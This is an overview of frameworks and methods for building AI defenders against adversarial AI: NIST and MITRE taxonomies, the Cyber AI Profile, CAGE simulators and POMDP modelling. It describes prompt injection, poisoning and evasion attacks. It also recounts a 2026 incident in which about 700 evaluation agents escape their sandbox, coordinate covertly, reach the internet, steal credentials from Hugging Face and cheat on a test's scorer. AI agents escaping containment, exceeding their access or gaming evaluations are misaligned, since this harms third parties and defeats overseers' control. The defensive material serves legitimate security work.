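# Building AI Systems That Detect and Counter Adversarial AI: Frameworks, Phases and Adoption

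## What adversarial AI is and what a defending system does

Adversarial AI, in the broad sense, covers attacks on AI and attacks by AI. In an attack on AI, someone tries to make a model err, leak information or fail by using its inputs, training data or external interfaces. In an attack by AI, an AI system does some or all of the attacker's work, and the target can be anything from a company's servers to a bank customer to another AI. A defending system consists of an AI model and the software, data and permissions it needs to detect or counter either kind of attack. Much of the research on such systems comes from computer security, where the defender protects a network from an intruder moving through it.

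### Attacks on AI and attacks by AI

In the best-known attack on AI, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that a person sees no difference, but an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence (*The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025). Attackers can also use AI. In a phishing campaign, for example, a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text, which can write and answer questions) composes a different, personal message for every employee of a firm, whether or not the employees use AI themselves.

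Authors do not agree on what to call attacks on AI and attacks that use AI. Schröer, Pajola and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting AI for Attacks*, call the first "adversarial AI" and the second "offensive AI". They found academic papers and press articles that confuse the two. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026), a survey, also uses "adversarial AI" only for attacks on models, although its title refers to threats driven by AI. In the scheme that Schröer and colleagues propose, offensive AI is always deliberate, so it excludes harm from negligence or a wrong setting. Adversarial AI need not be malicious, since engineers run the same attacks on their own models to find weaknesses, and then train the models on the results.

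Schröer and colleagues distinguish five cases, according to what does the attacking and what it hits:

| Attacker's means | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hacking | Software around an AI model | A bug in a machine-learning library |
| Simple tricks or statistics | An AI model | Misspelled words that slip past a spam filter |
| AI | An AI model | A neural network generates malware that a learned detector accepts as harmless |
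| AI | Software around an AI model | An automated tool scans an AI platform for weaknesses |
| AI | People, or systems without AI | Phishing emails from a language model |

### Evasion, poisoning, and the difference between a model and a system

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), divides attacks on AI by whether they happen during training or deployment. In an evasion attack, which happens during deployment, the attacker changes an input slightly so that the model gives a different answer, as with the panda. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker inserts or alters some of the examples the model learns from. For instance, someone who slips doctored samples into a malware detector's training data can teach it to label malware as legitimate software.

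Poisoning does longer-lasting damage than evasion, which gets an intrusion past an otherwise sound detector. Poisoning changes the detector itself, and the fault stays until somebody finds the bad data and retrains the detector. Network detectors that learn from the traffic they collect are vulnerable to poisoning because an intruder can produce some of that traffic.

Language models have brought further weaknesses. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as an email signature or a file description. Older classifiers are immune because they don't follow instructions. But a defending system that uses a language model to read logs can be attacked this way, because an intruder may have written part of those logs.

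All of these are attacks on a model, the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. A system is the model plus everything built around it. Schröer and colleagues point out that ChatGPT is a system, because it combines a language model with software that prepares the input, runs safety checks and formats the answer. An attacker can attack this software without touching the model. Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks to conventional computer security, which is reasonable for a taxonomy, but anyone defending an AI service must protect both the model and the software around it.

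### Red, blue and green agents

Current defending systems rely mostly on two kinds of AI. One is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. It takes actions in an environment, receives a reward or a penalty, and over many rounds learns which actions earn the most reward. On a network, the actions might be inspecting a machine, restoring it to a clean state, or setting up a decoy, which is a fake service that no legitimate user needs.

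The other kind is the language-model agent, a large language model with tools and permission to take a series of actions towards a goal. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, examines the result and revises the plan, using some form of memory to carry information from one round to the next. A language model that only answers a question does none of this. In security work, the agent's tools could be a log search or a command that disconnects a machine from the network.

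Researchers usually develop these defenders in simulated networks, where red agents attack, blue agents defend and green agents stand in for ordinary users. The CAGE contests, a series of simulated network-defence problems, include all three. Green agents account for much of the difficulty. In one CAGE scenario they set off false alarms, according to *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024). In the fourth contest, which *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) describes, a green agent occasionally falls for a phishing message and lets the red agent in. Blue agents also lose points whenever green agents cannot use the network, so a blue agent that disconnected every machine would stop the intruder but still score badly.

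### When an AI attacker meets an AI defender

Both senses of adversarial AI apply when an AI attacks a network that another AI defends. *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) sets up this contest in two simulators, CAGE 4 and CyberWheel. The defending (blue) agents were trained by reinforcement learning. Researchers had tested such defenders almost entirely against attacking (red) agents that followed a fixed script.

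The Trident attacker has three parts. One condenses the logs of earlier attacks into a summary. A fairly small language model, with 7 billion parameters, reads the summary and writes a plan. Another model turns the plan into a program, which runs against the live defender. The outcome becomes the planner's reward, and only the planner learns. The researchers barred it from looking up hidden facts about the simulation, such as which services were decoys, which limited it to what an intruder could observe.

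Compared with the standard scripted attacker, the trained planner worsened the scores of four leading CAGE 4 defenders by 628% on average. This figure can exceed 100% because defenders in CAGE 4 collect penalties, which can grow to several times their former total. In CyberWheel, the planner eliminated more than 99% of the defender's reward. The planner also learned to avoid decoys, which the scripted attackers had never done.

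This attack by AI was also an attack on AI, because much of the gain came from weaknesses in what the defenders had learned. The result shows that a good score against a scripted attacker is poor evidence of safety against one that adapts. It is weaker evidence of how such defenders would perform on a real network, where neither side has a simulator's defined list of moves.

### Three phases of building a defending system

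Building a defending system involves a model phase, a training phase and a testing phase. "Model" here has its older meaning of a description. In the model phase, the builders describe the attacker, the environment and the defender's possible actions, and choose the kind of AI to use. This description provides an environment for training and a way to score the system's actions. In the training phase, they fit the system using data, simulated attacks or play against an attacking agent. In the testing phase, they measure how it performs on attacks and environments it was not fitted to, and record where it works and where it fails for the people who must decide whether to use it live.

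CybORG, the simulator behind the CAGE contests, was built for this handover. *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023), a review of the field, describes how a blue agent first trains in the simulator and then moves to an emulator, a set of virtual machines in Amazon's cloud that is much closer to a working network.

No standard sets the names of these phases. NIST's taxonomy has only a training stage and a deployment stage, with testing usually in between. Lazer and colleagues report one life cycle for language models that runs from data collection to deployment, and another based on the security incident, with phases before, during and after it. Other schemes add monitoring once the system is live. The schemes differ mostly in where one phase ends and the next begins, but a plan that stops at testing omits the period when real attackers appear.

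### A short history

Spam filters were the first AI systems to face determined opponents every day. In January 2004, John Graham-Cumming gave a very small-scale example of AI attacking AI at a spam conference at MIT. He showed that one machine-learning filter could defeat another by learning which words to add to a message to get it through. Other researchers reported in the same year that spammers could beat simple filters by adding "good words". Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against a spam classifier. The oldest work on offensive AI that Schröer and colleagues cite is also from 2008, and used machine learning to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out.

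Between 2012 and 2014, several groups showed that these tricks also work on more complex models, which many researchers had hoped would resist them. The altered images that fooled neural networks, including the panda, made the problem widely known.

Work on autonomous defenders sped up later. CybORG appeared in 2021, and three CAGE contests had taken place by September 2023, two involving a small company network and one involving a network of drones, according to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023). By 2023 researchers were also testing language models as attackers. Masukawa and colleagues list a set of capture-the-flag exercises from that year, in which the attacker must retrieve a hidden piece of data. A larger set followed in 2024, and other researchers tested the models on penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). State-linked hacking groups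 were by then using commercial chatbots for tasks such as background research on their targets. In June 2025, however, Schröer and colleagues described AI agents that could carry out the stages of an attack as "still hypothetical".

### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

That changed thirteen months later, in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face without any person telling them to. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

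OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened when the company used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack software. The models ran as agents, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, in environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may have had no solution, but the agents seldom gave up on them. They found a way to exchange messages, then a way onto the internet, and eventually ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, where they took credentials and a limited amount of private data.

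The best figures on scale come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. They could already produce the right answers by cheating, but they reasoned as if the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

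These counts deserve some caution because METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, its data lacked a small part of the activity, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI called the number of attackers accurate.

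According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), earlier attackers had used AI to write code or phishing emails, or to automate single tasks. In the Hugging Face breach, the agents carried out the entire attack. The incident might not count as offensive AI under the strict definition that Schröer and colleagues use, because nobody intended the harm, but Hugging Face still had an intruder in its network.

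It also had a defending system, which Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described on July 16, five days before OpenAI announced its involvement. A language model separated real signals from daily noise in the security alerts, and the connections between those signals exposed the break-in. Language-model agents then analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and distinguish real damage from diversions. This took hours instead of the days the company would normally expect. Hugging Face fixed the vulnerabilities, replaced the credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform.

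However, the defence worked only after the intruders had moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. One of Hugging Face's first fixes was to ensure that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. For the log analysis, the company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. It advises other defenders to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident.

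## Choosing a framework

Before building a defending system, an organisation has to decide which attacks to plan for, what it wants to achieve and which assets need protection. A framework, meaning a written scheme of things to build, check or decide, can help. Some frameworks list existing attacks, some list outcomes to aim for, and others match protections to assets. There is much less guidance on how to build and test the defending system itself, which is hardest on organisations too small to work it out alone.

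### Which attacks exist

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues sorts attacks by whether they occur during training or after deployment, the type of machine learning, the attacker's goals and capabilities, and how much the attacker knows about the target. For example, suppose an intruder wants a deployed malware detector to accept one particular program. The intruder can submit files and see the verdicts, but knows nothing about how the detector works inside. With those facts, a builder can start to simulate the attack.

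NIST published an edition of the taxonomy in January 2024 and revised it in March 2025. According to HSToday's *NIST Releases Final Report on AI/ML Cybersecurity Threats and Mitigations*, the 2025 edition concentrates on generative AI and predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts. On November 9, 2026, Vassilev and colleagues released a draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102 E2026, and invited comments until December 18.

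NIST (2026) announced that its new draft focuses on attacks on AI agents and ways to mitigate them. The draft adds an index of these attacks alongside the general one, so that a security team can look up a particular attack and refer to it precisely. The 2025 edition also discussed agents, but the extra attention makes sense because someone who hijacks an agent, including one used for defense, may be able to delete files or change settings, while someone who fools a classifier only gets a wrong answer.

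The draft also uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", where earlier editions had "AI". Most writers use "superintelligence" for an AI far more capable than people, but NIST applies its term to systems that already exist. The draft's abstract is nearly identical to the previous edition's (NIST, 2025), except that "SI systems" replaces "AI systems". NIST's bulletin does not define the term or explain the change. NIST (2026) also uses "SI" in the draft SI Risk Management Framework it released on December 9 to succeed its AI Risk Management Framework. It therefore helps to search for both terms when looking for NIST's guidance.

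MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, maintains a more practical catalogue called ATLAS. It lists techniques for attacking AI, in a layout borrowed from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer networks. ATLAS also gives each countermeasure a number. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) recommends ATLAS as a source of information on prompt injections and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). It also cites ATLAS countermeasures throughout. For example, it cites AML.M0024, "AI Telemetry Logging", where it advises keeping the logs, inputs and outputs of a defending system after an incident.

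Neither catalogue is enough for a defender who expects attacks by AI. An AI intruder can use the same network scanners and password crackers as a human, so many of its methods belong in ATT&CK. Megas and colleagues often cite ATT&CK in their advice on stopping such intruders.

### Which outcomes to reach

The Cyber AI Profile adds AI to a framework that security teams already know, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0. The framework is voluntary and lists outcomes instead of technical steps. It has six functions. Govern covers strategy and policy, Identify covers knowing one's assets and risks, and Protect covers safeguards. Detect, Respond and Recover deal with an attack that is under way or over. The functions are divided into 22 categories, and these into 106 subcategories that each describe a specific outcome.

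A "community profile" adapts the framework to a group with shared needs. NIST has written profiles for manufacturers, banks and telecommunications companies, and more than 6,500 people joined the group that advised on the AI profile. The AI profile does not define "AI", and its guidance is meant to cover everything from old expert systems to agents.

Megas and colleagues go through the subcategories with three focus areas in mind:

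- Secure is about protecting an organisation's own AI systems, along with the data and suppliers they depend on. The AI could be a restaurant's demand forecaster or the software that balances loads on a power grid.
- Defend is about using AI for security work, such as sorting alerts, and about the risks of doing so.
- Thwart is about withstanding attackers who use AI, for instance to write phishing emails or to run several stages of a break-in.

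Secure therefore deals mainly with attacks on AI, and Thwart with attacks by AI. A defending system belongs under Defend, but the other two areas also apply because it is an AI system that someone may attack, and the attacker may be another AI.

The document proposes a priority for each subcategory in each focus area: 1 for high, 2 for moderate and 3 for "foundational". According to the document, foundational does not mean low, and every subcategory deserves some thought. Each rating comes with notes on what AI changes about the outcome and a list of other documents that may help. Entries under Defend often include ways in which AI could do part of the work. Where the document lists nothing specific to AI, it refers readers to standard cybersecurity practices.

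For example, in the subcategory DE.CM-09, "DE" stands for Detect and "CM" for continuous monitoring. The subcategory's outcome is that the organisation monitors its hardware, software, running programs and data for signs of trouble.

It has priority 1 under Secure. An AI system can write and run its own code, so the organisation needs new ways to track what the system does. The organisation might check the system's inputs for signs of manipulation and its outputs for odd behaviour.

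The rating under Defend is also 1. Megas and colleagues suggest using AI to flag anomalies and connect suspicious events, or having a team of agents watch the network and check defensive actions. They add that someone must monitor these defensive systems too. If one writes unexpected files or contacts an unfamiliar service, an attacker may have manipulated it.

The rating drops to 2 under Thwart. An attacker's AI may run on the victim's own computers, so defenders should look for unexplained use of computing power.

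The advice is sensible, but the evidence behind it is uneven. The Defend entry includes no measurements to support its claim that AI spots unusual patterns faster than people and other automated tools. Hugging Face used AI to help detect the July break-in but detected it late, so that case only partly supports the claim.

Megas and colleagues also call the rating process subjective and base it on expert opinion and observations in the field. NIST (2026) acknowledged in a discussion paper that priorities depend on how an organisation uses AI and how mature its security is. An organisation can change the ratings, drop a focus area or start with the high priorities alone.

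All of this comes from a preliminary draft dated December 16, 2025, which may still change significantly. NIST planned to release a fuller "initial public draft" in 2026 and held three online working sessions in April and May, the last on the Profile's usability (NIST, 2026). But in mid-November the project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still had the status "Reviewing Comments" and listed no newer draft. The roadmap NIST showed at a working session includes a third workshop and possibly a second public draft before the final version (NIST, 2026). An organisation that adopts the Profile now should expect to revisit its choices.

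### Which assets need which protection

A list of outcomes can leave a security team unsure who should protect what. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, had a related problem at RSAC 2026, a large trade conference, where by the end of a day he could not tell which products matched the controls he needed. Vendors told him that they secured AI, or that they used AI for security, "sometimes in the same sentence", he wrote for SANS, a security training organisation. He and Sounil Yu then created the AI Defense Matrix, a free grid with the six functions of the Cybersecurity Framework as columns and eight kinds of AI asset as rows.

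Some of the rows in *Making Sense of Security for AI* (Zeltser, 2026) cover infrastructure: the platforms that run AI, the coding and orchestration tools on employees' devices, and the traffic between the organisation and AI services. The model, its training data and its runtime data each have a row. Runtime data includes users' prompts and an agent's stored memory. The remaining rows cover code written by AI and the identities of AI agents, meaning their accounts, keys and permissions.

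With separate rows for training data and runtime data, a team can plan for poisoning and prompt injection separately. Yu and Zeltser give an asset its own row if it needs protection beyond ordinary security measures. They merge two assets if the same team would protect both with the same kind of tool.

To use the matrix, a security leader checks whether the organisation has a process or technology for each of the 48 cells. The cell for detecting attacks on orchestration tools, for instance, covers prompt-injection tests and software that spots unusual behaviour by agents. Zeltser suggests starting with the Govern column to establish who owns each asset. The empty cells are the organisation's gaps. Vendors can use the same grid to show which cells their products cover, instead of claiming to cover everything.

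An empty cell isn't always urgent, and the matrix has no priority ratings like those in the Cyber AI Profile. Zeltser advises using knowledge of the business to interpret the gaps. He and Yu are unsure whether they grouped the assets correctly. They asked security leaders to complete a survey and have since renamed two of the rows.

The matrix covers AI only as something to protect. Products that use AI to solve older security problems go in the Cyber Defense Matrix, which Yu created a decade ago. A defending AI system therefore belongs in both, with its model and credentials in the new matrix and its detection of intruders in the old one.

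Another way to look for gaps is to ask when each protection takes effect. *Defense-in-Depth Model of Countermeasures against Adversarial AI Attacks* (Mulgund, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research literature and sorts countermeasures into preventive, detective and corrective controls. Screening training data for tampering is preventive, flagging suspicious inputs is detective, and restoring an earlier version of a poisoned model is corrective. "Defence in depth" is the older security principle of using several layers of protection, so that an attack that gets through one may fail at the next.

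Mulgund and colleagues found that researchers had concentrated on automated preventive and detective controls, and called for more work on procedures and regulatory compliance. Procedures cost little compared with new software, and they specify, for example, who may switch off a defending system at night. A team that chose its defences only from research papers could easily end up with a good detector but no plan for when it fails.

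### How to build and test the defending system

The Cyber AI Profile does contain advice on training and testing. To keep a defending system working under attack, Megas and colleagues suggest adversarial training (training a model on attacks so that it learns to withstand them), combining several models, and switching automatically to a trusted earlier version if the current one fails. Before deployment, they recommend testing the system with adversarial inputs and blocking its release if safety or quality drops. They also warn that even a small change to a model can have effects that nobody can predict without testing the changed model.

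Their advice on measurement is the most specific. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can mislead when attacks are rare. If 5 of 1,000 alerts are real attacks, a tool that labels every alert harmless is 99.5% accurate. Two other measures are more useful. Precision is the share of the tool's alarms that are real attacks, and recall is the share of real attacks that set off an alarm. People often combine them into an F1 score:

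F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Megas and colleagues caution that this score can hide what matters to a particular organisation. Suppose one tool has a precision of 90% and a recall of 60%, and another has the reverse. Both have an F1 score of 72%, but the first tool misses four attacks in ten and the second misses one in ten. However, four in ten of the second tool's alarms are false, compared with one in ten of the first tool's.

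This is still far from a method, because Megas and colleagues leave each organisation to decide how to reach the outcomes. Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's summary, points out that the Profile refers to other documents instead of giving specific instructions. NIST is also writing "control overlays", which list the security controls from its large catalogue that matter most for particular uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. These should be closer to instructions, although they cover securing AI systems in general. RedAI, a checklist for testing the security of AI on ships, is much narrower.

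The table compares the five main frameworks by what they contribute to each phase.

| Framework | Purpose | Main users | Model phase | Training phase | Testing phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST attack taxonomy | Name and classify attacks on AI | People who design, deploy, evaluate or govern AI | Headings for describing an attacker | Attacks on training, with countermeasures | Types of attack to include in tests |
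| MITRE ATLAS | Catalogue attack techniques and countermeasures | Security analysts and testers | Techniques to plan for | Numbered countermeasures | Techniques to imitate |
| Cyber AI Profile | Set outcomes and priorities | Organisations that use or build AI, or face attackers who do | Threats, risks and limits on the system's autonomy | Adversarial training, use of several models | Choice of measures, adversarial tests, checks before release |
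| AI Defense Matrix | Find gaps and assign owners | Security leaders and vendors | List of assets to protect | Training data as an asset | Some tests, such as for prompt injection |
| Preventive, detective and corrective scheme (Mulgund and colleagues) | Sort countermeasures | Security managers, auditors and researchers | A check for missing kinds of control | Countermeasures from published research | Outside its purpose |

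Whichever framework an organisation picks, testing before release can't permanently establish that an AI system is secure. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Those theorems showed that any consistent system of mathematical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

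### Which frameworks a small hospital would use

A hospital might buy an AI tool that ranks its security alerts by urgency and suggests responses, such as disconnecting a computer. If the hospital has only two security staff, they can't work through a framework with 106 subcategories in three focus areas.

They should start with only the outcomes rated 1 in the Defend column of the Cyber AI Profile, a kind of shortcut that Megas and colleagues explicitly allow. The most relevant is RS.MA-02, which concerns sorting and validating incident reports. It has priority 2 under Secure and Thwart but 1 under Defend, where the profile suggests using AI to speed up the sorting and having people review the results. For the hospital, this could mean letting the tool rank alerts by itself but requiring a person's approval before it disconnects anything, because a wrong decision could cut off a machine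 that a patient depends on.

Other Defend outcomes rated 1 include ones on legal duties and staff training. The security logs may contain patient information, so the hospital must check where the tool sends them. The training means teaching two people to recognise when the tool has invented an explanation or when someone has manipulated it.

The AI Defense Matrix comes next, because the tool is itself a target. The rows for the model, runtime data, traffic and agent identities matter most, so the staff don't need all 48 cells. The Govern column is a good place to begin. There they would write down who is responsible for the tool, what its account can do and which outside services it uses. If the tool relies on a commercial language model, they should find out in advance whether the model's safety filters will block the hospital's logs, as happened to Hugging Face. The training data row can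 wait unless the vendor retrains the tool on the hospital's alerts, which would expose it to poisoning.

After that, the staff could spend an hour with ATLAS to find a few attacks to discuss with the vendor. An intruder could, for example, put an instruction in a file name for the tool to treat the alert as harmless. The staff can use the scheme from Mulgund and colleagues as a last check on the plan. The limit on the tool's permissions is a preventive control, and reading a random sample of low-ranked alerts every week is a detective one. For a corrective control, the hospital needs a way to turn off the ranking and sort alerts by hand, and a rule for when to do so. The staff can leave the NIST taxonomy until a contract or a vendor's test report uses a term they don't know.

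The plan doesn't answer the hardest questions about training. The hospital can't learn from the frameworks whether the vendor trained the tool on networks like its own, with old medical devices and staff who log in at all hours. The frameworks also don't specify how many of the hospital's own alerts the tool needs before its rankings are reliable, or how often the vendor should retrain it.

The entry leaves testing just as open. Megas and colleagues explain why the hospital should choose its measures carefully, but the entry doesn't specify a pass mark or a number of test attacks. The number matters because a tool that catches all ten of ten simulated attacks could still miss about a quarter of similar attacks, at the 95% confidence level. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 5%, it would have to catch 59 out of 59. Both figures assume that real attacks resemble the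 simulated ones, but an adaptive attacker will try to make them different.

Two people are unlikely to run 59 realistic attacks on a working hospital. They can ask the vendor for results from comparable networks, including tests in which the attacker knew about the tool and changed methods. They can also insist on a staged trial before letting the tool act.

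## The model phase: describing the attacker, the network and the defender

Mistakes in the model phase are hard to find later, because training and testing usually rely on the same description of the attacker, the network and the defender.

CAGE Challenge 2 is a good example because its description is short enough to cover in full. Its organisers belong to The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. They released it in April 2022, according to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, and researchers still use it to compare defenders.

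### The attacker's goal, knowledge and budget

CAGE 2 has two scripted attackers, B-line and Meander. Both start on one user's computer and try to reach a critical server. B-line knows part of the network's layout in advance and takes the shortest route, while Meander tries to take over the whole network on the way.

The choice of attacker matters because a defender trained against one can do much worse against another. In *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) trained a defender against the B-line attacker alone. It averaged -19.0 against B-line, where zero is a perfect score, but -104.1 against another attacker, Meander.

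*COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that write new protections for a network after an attack, and it describes in detail what the attacker knows. The attacker already controls one machine and has a working login for another. It also knows where to find sensitive files and where to send them, but it has only an ordinary user's permissions and must discover everything else. It knows nothing about the defending system and never changes its plan. Because the attack stays the same, the researchers can replay it with a new protection in place and attribute any difference to the protection, but their results don't apply to adaptive attackers.

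The attacker's budget is harder to describe, because AI is changing what attacks cost. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, propose finding the steps that AI could make cheaper and concentrating defences there. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, has four stages:

1. Collect typical attacks. They examined more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past breaches, and settled on seven types, including phishing and malware.
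2. Split each attack into steps, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final goal, and find the expensive ones, or bottlenecks.
3. Design tests of how well an AI model performs those steps.
4. Run the tests and estimate how much the model would lower the cost of each attack.

To check the bottlenecks, ten security experts at Google estimated the labour and money needed to repeat 13 major attacks without AI. The attacks included Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and the WannaCry ransomware. A step counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total. Weaponisation, which means preparing the malicious software, was a bottleneck in nine attacks and averaged 36% of the total. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven attacks and averaged 19%. Installing the software on the victim's machines averaged 3%.

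With these averages, using AI to halve the cost of weaponisation would make an attack 18% cheaper, while halving the cost of installation would save less than 2%. Builders can use such estimates to decide which attackers to simulate. For example, if AI makes reconnaissance cheap, more intruders will already know the network's layout when they arrive, as B-line does.

The percentages are rough because they come from a few people's estimates of unusually damaging attacks. The costs may be quite different for a hospital worried about ordinary ransomware. Adding up costs also misses cases where AI supplies a skill that a group lacks, making a previously impossible attack possible even if the step that needs the skill is a small share of the total cost.

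Rodriguez and colleagues' published test results are now out of date. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of their 50 challenges and only one of the 12 hard ones. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro could solve 11 of 12 hard challenges but none of 13 new ones that required an attack from start to finish, according to the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

A year later, AI models could complete such attacks even on a well-defended network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a test network called Zero Energy with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run without human help. Their cyber safeguards were off, so the public versions might not do the same. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026),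 from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agency urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. An attacker model that assumes only well-funded groups can carry out long, complex attacks needs the same revision.

### What the defender can see and do

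*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) describes the CAGE 2 network, which has 13 machines, or hosts, in three subnets with firewalls between them. The attacker starts in the user subnet, which has five hosts. It has to pass through the enterprise subnet, which has three hosts and the defender's own machine, to reach the operational subnet. The operational subnet has four hosts, including the critical server.

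Each turn, the defender receives four bits about each of the 13 hosts, 52 in total, describing the host's state and any sign of the attacker. The defender then picks one of 145 actions. Two of them, waiting and monitoring, apply to the whole network. The other 143 are 11 actions for each host: analyse it, remove malicious software, restore it to a clean state, or set up one of eight kinds of decoy.

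The 52 bits don't always reveal where the attacker is. Researchers therefore describe the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, define one as a list of seven items, (S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ):

- S is the set of states. A state is the full truth about the network, including which hosts the attacker controls.
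- A is the set of actions, 145 in CAGE 2.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the network moves from state s to state s′ when the defender takes action a. It includes the behaviour of the attacker and the users.
- R is the set of possible rewards. In CAGE 2 these are mostly penalties.
- Ω is the set of possible observations, here patterns of 52 bits.
- O(o | s, a) is the probability of observing o when the network is in state s and the defender has taken action a.
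- γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future rewards count.

The defender needs a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy maximises the expected value of

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. If γ is 0.99, a penalty 100 turns later counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the past adds nothing for anyone who knows the current state. The defender doesn't know it, however, and past observations can help it guess. It can keep a belief b, which assigns a probability to every possible state, and update it each turn:

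b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum predicts where the attacker may have moved. The factor in front of it gives more weight to the states that best explain the new observation. The ∝ means that the results still need to be scaled to add up to 1.

Updating the belief exactly soon becomes impractical. Even if each host could only be clean, partly controlled or fully controlled, 13 hosts would have about 1.6 million possible combinations of states. Learned defenders therefore usually approximate the belief. McFadden and colleagues recommend giving the defender several recent observations at once, or using a neural network with some form of memory.

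### What counts as a loss: restoring a host or waiting

A CAGE 2 defender loses points while the attacker holds a host, and loses more if the host is important. It also loses points for restoring a host, because restoring it interrupts its users. The best action therefore depends on how likely it is that the attacker controls the host.

Suppose an alert fires on 70% of compromised hosts and 5% of clean ones. Restoring a host costs 1, and leaving a compromised one alone costs 5. An alert has just fired on one machine. If 10% of hosts are compromised, Bayes' rule gives

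P(compromised | alert) = (0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 61%

Waiting has an expected loss of 5 × 0.61, or about 3, compared with 1 for restoring the host, so the defender should restore it. But if only 1% of hosts are compromised, the same alert raises the probability that this host is compromised to 12%. The expected loss from waiting is then about 0.6, so the defender should wait.

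The detector and the costs are the same in both cases, so only the assumed attack rate determines the action. Restoring is worthwhile when the probability of compromise is above 20%. With this detector, an alert raises the probability above 20% if more than about 1.8% of hosts are compromised. A defender trained in a simulator with many successful attacks could therefore restore far too many machines on a network where few are compromised.

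The costs matter just as much. If leaving a compromised host alone cost 50 instead of 5, restoring it would be the right choice even at the 1% attack rate. Builders have to get these numbers from people who know how losing a given machine for an hour would affect the organization, since the effect will differ between a payroll server and an intensive-care monitor.

Real decisions also happen over time. At the 1% rate, a second alert would raise the probability to about 66% if the two alerts were independent, but they might not be, since one harmless program can trigger both. The attacker may spread while the defender waits for the second alert. Hicks and colleagues cite work by Hammar and Stadler that treats this as an "optimal stopping" problem, in which the defender decides each turn whether to keep watching or intervene. This kind of model suits intruders who stay hidden for months, because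 it doesn't have to end after a fixed number of turns.

A badly chosen score can also reward the wrong behaviour. McFadden and colleagues give the example of a defender that locks every account. Hicks and colleagues recommend simple rewards tied closely to the real goal, and experiments by Bates and colleagues support this.

### When the attacker can respond

A POMDP treats the attacker as part of the environment, like the weather, but a real attacker can respond to the defender. In the example above, an attacker who knew the defender's rule could keep the share of compromised hosts below 1.8%, and the defender would ignore every alert.

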